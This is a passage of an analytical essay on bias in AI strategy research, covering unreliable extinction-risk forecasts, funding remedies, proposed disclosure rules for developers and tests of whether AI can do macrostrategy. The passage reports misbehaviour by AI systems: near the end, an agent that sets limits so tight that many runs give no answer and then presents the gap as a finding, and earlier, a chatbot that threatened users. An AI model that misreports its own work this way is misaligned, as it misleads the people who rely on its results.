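The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to the numbers that speculative work produces. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they find no sound way to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past cases closely resemble extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

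That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said very close to zero.

A good forecasting record doesn't show whom to trust about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why by imagining two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Their forecasts differ only on the roughly 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and the usual scoring rules barely penalize the error there. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts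 under one common rule, and about a trillion under another, to be confident of seeing the better forecaster score higher.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. People's accuracy on those questions barely correlated with their views on existential risk. Short-term forecasts can normally help identify good judges, but the results so far don't favour either the worried or the unworried. The next large group of answers is due in 2030.

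Narayanan and Kapoor object only to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, particularly to restrict AI development. They accept academic forecasts of extinction, and they support forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs. But they also say that restricting development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader replied, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that.

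Their objection also applies more to probabilities than to questions. It is a serious problem for an estimate like nonplus's 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. It hardly affects research on who could legally stop an automated army, or on what rights digital minds should have, because that research doesn't need a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers supplement experts' probabilities with other tools for handling uncertainty.

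### How weak work survives

Some people inside the field are harsher. In a comment about working at Forethought, Hadshar reports that some of her colleagues consider most research on the future of AI poor and expect it to make no difference. They also think researchers can very easily fill their time with things that are interesting but pointless. She agrees that these are real dangers. But these colleagues want Forethought to focus harder on whatever has the most impact, and she worries that this focus kills curiosity and tempts people to work on what makes them feel useful.

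This is second-hand and nobody has counted the bad papers, but people rarely say such things about their own field without some reason. The lack of feedback could explain the problem. Suppose two fields each reach 20 new conclusions a year, half of them wrong. In one field, tests expose half of the remaining wrong conclusions every year, so after ten years it has 100 correct conclusions and about 10 undetected wrong ones. The other field has no tests, so it has 100 of each. If a new paper relies on three earlier conclusions picked at random, the chance that all three are correct is about 75% in the first field and 12.5% in the second.

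Researchers in the second field could still find errors by arguing with one another, but argument may be a weak substitute for tests. Participants in the 2022 tournament were offered money to persuade each other and spent months trying, but the organisers found that few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

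When readers can't test a conclusion, they have to judge it by who reached it and how many respected people agree. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high estimate of the risk has become a way for people in AI safety to show their commitment. They also expect future forecasters to start from the tournament's published medians, so estimates could converge without anyone learning anything. Small fields are especially exposed to this. Hadshar said that Forethought had six researchers "with fairly correlated views", and that she would most like to hire someone who thought the organisation was getting a lot wrong.

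All of this weakens the case for adding people to speculative work, though it doesn't make the work useless. The allocation formula assumes that a question's value rises with the number of researchers working on it. If most of their work is poor and nobody can tell which of it is good, hiring ten more people could make the good work harder to find.

### The record of measurement and argument

Measurement has corrected several beliefs that matter for strategy, including beliefs about how much time people have to prepare for powerful AI. Superforecasters and domain experts in a forecasting tournament had both expected slower AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found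 that the superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

Another belief concerns how much AI speeds up programmers, which affects how quickly AI could accelerate its own development. In an early 2025 METR trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although outside experts and the developers themselves had thought it would save time.

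That finding soon went out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that developers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the new trial probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. METR was right to challenge a common assumption with the first trial, but anyone who based a long-term strategy on its 19% slowdown would have been wrong within months.

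Events can also test a strategy that is hard to quantify. In September 2023 Anthropic set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, partly in the hope that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't resolve the question either, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. More measurement had not produced agreement, and government action on AI safety had been slow.

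Yet the same policy is a good example of using argument to identify a problem before there was data. When Anthropic wrote it, language models were little more than chat programs. The company reasoned that later models might help people make biological weapons, and specified what protections such models would need. It first used those protections 20 months later, in May 2025, as a precaution and without being sure they were necessary. If it had waited for clear evidence, it might still not have adopted them. Argument was less helpful for the more distant future. Anthropic described the early safeguards in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it was hard to say what much more capable models would require.

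H. G. Wells warned about atomic bombs 32 years before anyone built one. But he is famous partly because he was right, and many other writers imagined weapons that never existed. A few striking cases can show that argument sometimes works, but not how often, so a fair comparison with measurement would have to include the warnings that did not come true as well as the data that misled people.

### Are speculative risks a distraction?

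Some critics think speculative risks already get too much attention. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a focus on existential risk distracts people from harms they can observe today. That is true only if attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

The surveys and counts discussed earlier give this charge only limited support. Nearly two-thirds of the Americans in Anthropic's survey feared that AI would cause job losses, so talk of extinction hasn't displaced more ordinary worries like that one. US federal documents mention security flaws and privacy far more often than the concentration of power. Franklin's comparison of prominent laws and company policies fits the charge better, because long-term and existential risks scored more than twice as high as economic ones, though both averages were below the score for a bare mention.

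The charge also treats all speculative risks as one group. Leading AI companies write a great deal about losing control of AI and very little about who should control it. Someone could reasonably think the first gets too much attention and the second too little.

### What each side needs to be true

Wei Dai's argument depends on leaders waiting until the problems they understand are solved, and waiting long enough for the extra time to matter. Researchers could check this by listing major AI releases, recording what delayed each one and for how long, and seeing whether the release came soon after the problem was solved. The Mythos case is only one entry in such a list, and it comes from a company that talks about safety more than most.

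Wei Dai's argument also depends on explanations working, so that leaders who come to understand a problem will wait for it to be solved too. Someone could start to test this by asking officials and executives about each of the 25 problems on his list now and again in two years. He says wider understanding is the right measure of his success, and that his main weakness so far has been his limited reach beyond the online forum where he writes.

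It is much harder to check whether the illegible problems are as serious as Wei Dai believes. He avoided giving examples at first because he expected most people to misunderstand or dismiss them. He may be right, but this means a sceptical reaction can't count as evidence against him. One commenter suspected that many of the problems on any such list "will have been neglected for good reason", and thought most of the philosophical ones could wait until people had an advanced AI that accepted correction. Whether that would work depends on who corrects the AI and what they want, which is itself one of the problems on his list.

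The case for staying near the data assumes that most speculative answers are wrong or useless, and that good ones are hard to recognise. It also assumes that the hard questions can wait, or will become easier as data accumulates. Historians of the field could test how good speculative answers have been by scoring every prediction in ten-year-old macrostrategy papers that is specific enough to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, already does something similar for recent forecasts by comparing a survey's predictions with what happened. The survey helps track a view in which AI automates AI research and then improves very quickly, with a range of dangers to humanity. Yearly scores can show whether AI is improving as fast as that view requires, but not whether its account of the dangers is right. By the time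 events show that, it may be too late to use the answer.

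## What could guard against the bias?

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for streetlight bias in AI strategy research. The evidence for possible safeguards comes from other fields, a few institutes, and reasoning about how each safeguard would work.

### Choosing questions before looking at data

Before looking at what data exists, a research group could list the decisions it wants to influence and what the people making them most need to know. It could also check its current projects against that list.

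Suppose an institute has ten researchers, each with one project. For each project, a colleague who doesn't work on it writes down the decision the project would inform, the proxy it uses, and the part of the question the proxy leaves out.

| Project | Decision it informs | Proxy | What the proxy leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test how well models find software flaws | Whether a company should release a model | Share of flaws found | Whether attackers would gain more than defenders |
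| Record AI use in three ministries | Whether to limit AI in government | Hours of use | Whether officials could take the work back |
| Compare incident-reporting laws in 12 countries | How to draft a new law | Wording of the laws | Whether companies comply |
| Track each country's share of advanced chips | Where to fund data centres | Number of chips | Who decides what runs on them |
| Survey the public on rights for AI systems | Whether to legislate on AI welfare | Share in favour | Whether AI systems can be harmed |
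| Forecast next year's coding scores | None named | Predicted score | What anyone should do about the result |
| Count job adverts that mention AI | Whether to expand retraining | Number of adverts | Whether workers keep their bargaining power |
| Test whether models refuse unlawful orders | What armies should require from suppliers | Refusal rate | Who decides whether an order is lawful |
| Rank companies' safety policies | None named | Number of promises | Whether companies keep costly promises |
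| Work out who could legally halt an automated army | How to write a law on military command | None | Whether those people would act |

Every proxy leaves something out, so an entry in the last column is no reason to drop a project. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many software flaws the model can find, even if the number doesn't show who will benefit. An omission shared by several projects is more informative. The projects on ministries, chips, job adverts and unlawful orders all leave out who would end up in control, and only the project on automated armies studies that directly. Nobody could name a decision that depends on the coding forecast or the ranking of safety policies. The institute could give those two researchers a month to find such a decision, and move them to the question of control if they can't.

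The table covers only existing projects. None of the ten projects concerns the long-run future, and nobody would notice that from the table alone, so the list of decisions has to come first.

Researchers can also fill in the form dishonestly, or just optimistically. They could write "informs policymakers" for almost any project. An entry is useful when researchers name the person who would make the decision and what that person would do differently after each possible result. Ngo gives similar advice to people who design AI evaluations.

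A harder problem is that people may disagree about which questions are important. Hall and Myers (*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, 2026) had AI models propose studies of American politics, then asked graders to compare the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. The human graders, who were doctoral candidates in American politics, did not consistently agree about which proposal would teach people more about an important question. If an institute lets one person set its list of questions, the list may therefore reflect little more than that person's taste. It would do better to have several people rank the questions separately and then argue about the differences. The difference in importance between a coding forecast and the prevention of a coup may be easier to judge than the difference between two respectable studies of elections.

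### Reserving posts for slow questions

A funder can set aside money for questions that don't produce quick results and judge that work by different standards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this separation. If a question needs a minimum number of people, the funder should pay for several research positions at once and make them long enough for researchers to use what they find.

The best evidence on funding terms is still the disputed comparison of biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with those on shorter federal grants. For AI strategy, the only evidence is the record of a few institutes.

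The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, when there was hardly any data on advanced AI. Its staff had unusual freedom to study subjects that most academics considered too speculative. GovAI, now a leading centre for research on AI governance, began as one of its programmes. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty prevented the institute from hiring or raising money, and it closed in April 2024. An institute like this evidently needs a secure host as well as willing donors.

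Forethought modelled itself partly on the Future of Humanity Institute, but it isn't part of a university. It aims to stay small, encourages senior researchers to follow their own instincts about what matters, and lets them publish freely. It has produced much of the recent work on AI-enabled coups and the quality of the long-run future. When it launched publicly in 2025, it had money from two rich donors until about March 2026, and wanted another $1–2 million to hire more easily and plan two years ahead. It was still operating in April 2026. Such short-term funding gives a group that studies the long-run future an incentive to produce something its donors will like before the money runs out, though Forethought's choice of subjects doesn't suggest that it gave in to this.

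Two institutes are too few to establish that reserved posts work. Both are also well known because their research was influential, and nobody has a list of groups that had the same freedom and achieved nothing. Hadshar reports that researchers easily fill their time with interesting but pointless work, which suggests how such groups might fail.

Forethought's answer is to hire from the few people with the best records of tackling hard questions about AI. That is sensible, but when nobody can check the conclusions, a researcher's record depends partly on their reputation among people who already agree with them. A funder could pay outside critics to look for mistakes in the researchers' reasoning every two years, without requiring the researchers to produce results on the same schedule.

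### Paying the first people to explore

Hoelzemann and colleagues found that competition weakens the streetlight effect, because latecomers to a popular project gain less from it. Funders could also weaken the bias by paying people to try something new.

The earlier example with five people and five projects shows how much funders would have to pay. Someone who explored alone would end up 0.4 worse off on average than if they stayed with the known project. Each additional explorer expects to lose slightly more, because someone else may find the best project anyway, and the fourth expects to lose about 0.59. A funder who paid 0.6 to anyone who tried an unknown project would therefore get four explorers for 2.4, and the group's expected total would rise from 30 to about 37.6.

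The funder could instead offer a prize of 6 to anyone who finds a high-value project. Each explorer has a 10% chance of winning, so the expected cost is the same, and nobody gets paid for pretending to search. But the judges would have to recognise a valuable discovery, which is hard for questions about values or power. For those questions, paying for the attempt is more practical, even though some of the money will go to people who achieve nothing.

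Another option is to give researchers less credit for work on questions that others have already studied. If a hiring committee valued a fifth test of coding skill less than a first study of automated armies, fewer people would write the fifth test. But later researchers also check earlier work, as Fithian did with METR's time horizons.

Rewarding whoever comes first encourages people to rush. A researcher might publish a thin paper on automated armies to claim the subject, and others might then avoid it because they think it has been covered. Weak work can last a long time in a field without tests. There is a little evidence that haste affects how people think about strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes a study by Kanis and colleagues of people working on business problems. Under time pressure, they considered fewer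 aspects of the problem, but in just as much depth. Funders could reduce the rush by sharing a reward among everyone who publishes on a new question within a year.

### Making companies produce the missing data

Researchers lack data on some questions only because the people who have it don't share it. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. They also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help an opponent in court. Such advice gives companies a reason not to write dangers down at all.

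Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for governments. All concern how developers work and what they disclose, and none limits what an AI system may do.

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | 1. Government institutes that study AI risks and test systems |
| Documents from developers | 2. Registration of powerful models; 3. basic facts and intended behaviour; 4. internal risk assessments; 5. independent risk assessments; 6. plans to reduce risks to society; 7. monitoring after release; 8. security measures; 9. use of computing power; 10. shutdown procedures |
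| Scrutiny of those documents | 11. Access for authorities, with an edited version for the public; 12. comparison of developers' documents in court |
| Other ways to learn about problems | 13. Labels on AI-generated content; 14. protection for whistleblowers; 15. incident reports |

Registration would cover models that a company uses only internally, so it could reveal a lead that sales figures miss.

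In an independent risk assessment, outsiders would test a model and report their access, methods and findings. Readers could then tell whether the testers had enough access to find something like a secret loyalty.

Monitoring after release would require developers to report regularly on how people use their systems and what effects this has. These reports would help fill the gap that Strauss and colleagues found in companies' published research.

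The documents would have some force because, if someone sued a developer, the court could compare its safety practices with those of its competitors. A company would therefore take a legal risk by doing much less than the others. Casper and colleagues hope developers would then compete to be careful.

According to their survey of seven jurisdictions, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and partly adopted five as of February 2025. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute. No jurisdiction allowed the comparison in court. California has since passed its law requiring safety plans and incident reports.

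Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the paperwork would burden developers by arguing that it is a much lighter burden than limits on AI systems, and that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Critics also object that disclosure would lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering it. That is a good reply as long as the evidence is balanced. If companies had to report every injury but not a gradual loss of oversight, the evidence could persuade policymakers to regulate the wrong thing.

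The goals would help least with the choice of values. A developer can document the behaviour it intends and test whether the model complies, but neither step can establish whether the company chose well. Monitoring might reveal early signs of lock-in, though not whether an outcome would last for centuries. The goals would help with some problems of power more than others. Registration and whistleblowers could expose an executive who secretly controls a model, but they would be much less useful against a head of state who controls automated soldiers, because the government would receive the reports.

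Casper and colleagues call their goals "risk-agnostic" because they don't assume which risks are serious. But someone still has to decide what an internal risk assessment covers. If a company uses criteria like OpenAI's, the assessment will leave out risks the company can't measure. The new data could also attract more researchers to the study of developers. To draw them to neglected subjects instead, as AlphaFold2 did in biology, governments would have to demand data on those subjects, for example on which public offices could no longer work without AI.

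### Panels, scenarios and early signs

Where nobody can collect data, researchers can at least organise people's judgement. The Delphi study did this for 24 risks and put power centralization among the most severe, a conclusion researchers could hardly have reached by counting incidents.

A panel's average is usually more accurate than a typical member, because some errors cancel out. Errors that members share do not. If one expert's typical error is *s*, the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, and the panel has *n* members, then:

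typical error of the average = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If each expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 100 experts is typically wrong by 1 point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 7.1 points, hardly better than the 7.4 points for ten experts with the same correlation. An organiser should therefore spend money on finding experts who think differently before adding more who think alike.

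Experts and superforecasters shared an error of this kind in the 2022 tournament, when both underestimated AI progress. The experts came closer, which is some reason to listen to specialists on the pace of AI but is little evidence about their judgement of coups. Nobody can fully check the Delphi panel's estimates until its five-year period ends in 2030.

Scenario exercises, in which people act out or write down a possible crisis step by step, are useful for finding questions that nobody had asked. An official playing the defence minister might discover that no law specifies who can switch off an automated unit. Most scenarios are not predictions, so whether they come true is a poor test of their value. The danger is that a detailed story can feel more likely than it is. A story with five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has only a 33% chance of happening.

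Researchers can also forecast early signs of a distant outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a country is heading for extreme concentration of power. If they see a sign that appears in 60% of such countries but also in 40% of others, such as AI making half of the tax office's decisions, their estimate should rise only to 27%. A sign that appears in 60% of such countries but only 5% of others, perhaps a government dismissing every official who could overrule the AI, would raise it to 75%. Choosing signs well therefore matters more than forecasting them precisely, though nobody has the data to fill in those percentages.

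Using forecasts as a safeguard can reproduce the bias they were meant to correct, because forecasters tend to choose signs that are easy to track. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that forecasts of AI timelines rely heavily on extending trend lines. Those lines mostly show things that are easy to measure, not how close AI is to doing AI research itself, which is what the forecasters want to know.

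### Having AI do macrostrategy

AI might eventually work on the hard questions that have too few researchers. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* argues that getting AI capable of macrostrategy even three to six months earlier could be "a huge deal". Such a system could help design institutions for digital beings, for example, or identify dangers from new technologies before they arrive.

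Forethought suggests preparing now by building tests and training data, teaching managers to get the most from new models, and arranging early access to models and computing power. It also suggests being ready to spend far more than $100 million on running the models. One aim would be a detailed plan for producing 100 times as much macrostrategy research as today.

AI may develop strategic judgement late without this effort. Wei Dai discussed on a Forethought podcast whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its skill in coding and science. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its answers, but macrostrategy has no answer key. Examples of excellent work are rare, and so are people who can recognise it. Forethought points to an existing set of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people, but thinks useful training data would require dozens of times more ratings.

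The quality of the raters matters at least as much as their number. Suppose one of two arguments is better, and raters whose errors are independent vote on which. If each rater is right 75% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, it takes about 100 raters to do as well. If raters are no better than chance, adding more won't help. The disagreement among Hall and Myers' graders suggests that raters could be close to chance when judging the importance of questions.

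Current models are much better at some parts of research than others. In Hall and Myers' test, 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each tried 15 times to propose a study. Graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten him on design. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its design comparisons. On the importance of the question, only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly did better than Snyder, and no OpenAI model won more than half the time.

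Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to strategy research than most tests are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6 Astra made a serious mistake of this kind in the previous month's round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). It capped the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important discovery about those models. A human reviewer could catch that error by looking at the settings, but might miss a similar one in an argument about the next century.

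The two tests gave different results about where models are weakest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments, nearly the opposite of Hall and Myers' result. Writing a convincing design is easier than making it work, which may explain part of the difference.

AI agents can also retreat to easier problems, as people do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two long runs in which agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, never fundamentally changed their approach, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. In their own reviews, the agents identified many of the problems that experts later raised, but they responded by adding caveats. A clear score is not always enough either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked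 agents to discover a new training technique and measured the improvement. The best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had published.

These results could soon be out of date, given how fast the research designs improved. Even so, organisations may hand the measurable parts of strategy to AI first. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter business strategy "where its performance is most measurable", rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Companies will delegate a decision more readily if they can score the results, limit the damage from mistakes, define success and hold someone accountable. Setting prices meets these conditions fairly well, while deciding how to divide the resources of space meets almost none of them.

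For now, AI may also be a poor substitute for careful thought about hard questions. In Kanis and colleagues' study, people who used a language model considered more aspects of a strategic problem but in less depth, and their foresight didn't improve.

If AI takes over measurable work, people should probably move to the hard questions. In the invented field of 110 researchers, the best split was 60 on the measurable question and 50 on the hard one. Suppose AI does the work of 1,000 researchers on the measurable question by itself. One more person there would add only 6/1,000, or 0.006, while even the 110th person on the hard question would add 5/110, or about 0.045, so all 110 should work on the hard question. If AI instead only makes each person on the measurable question ten times as productive, the best split stays at 60 and 50, because with logarithmic returns the boost adds the same amount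 however many people work there. But each of those people could publish far more papers than before, and the rewards for choosing the measurable question would grow.
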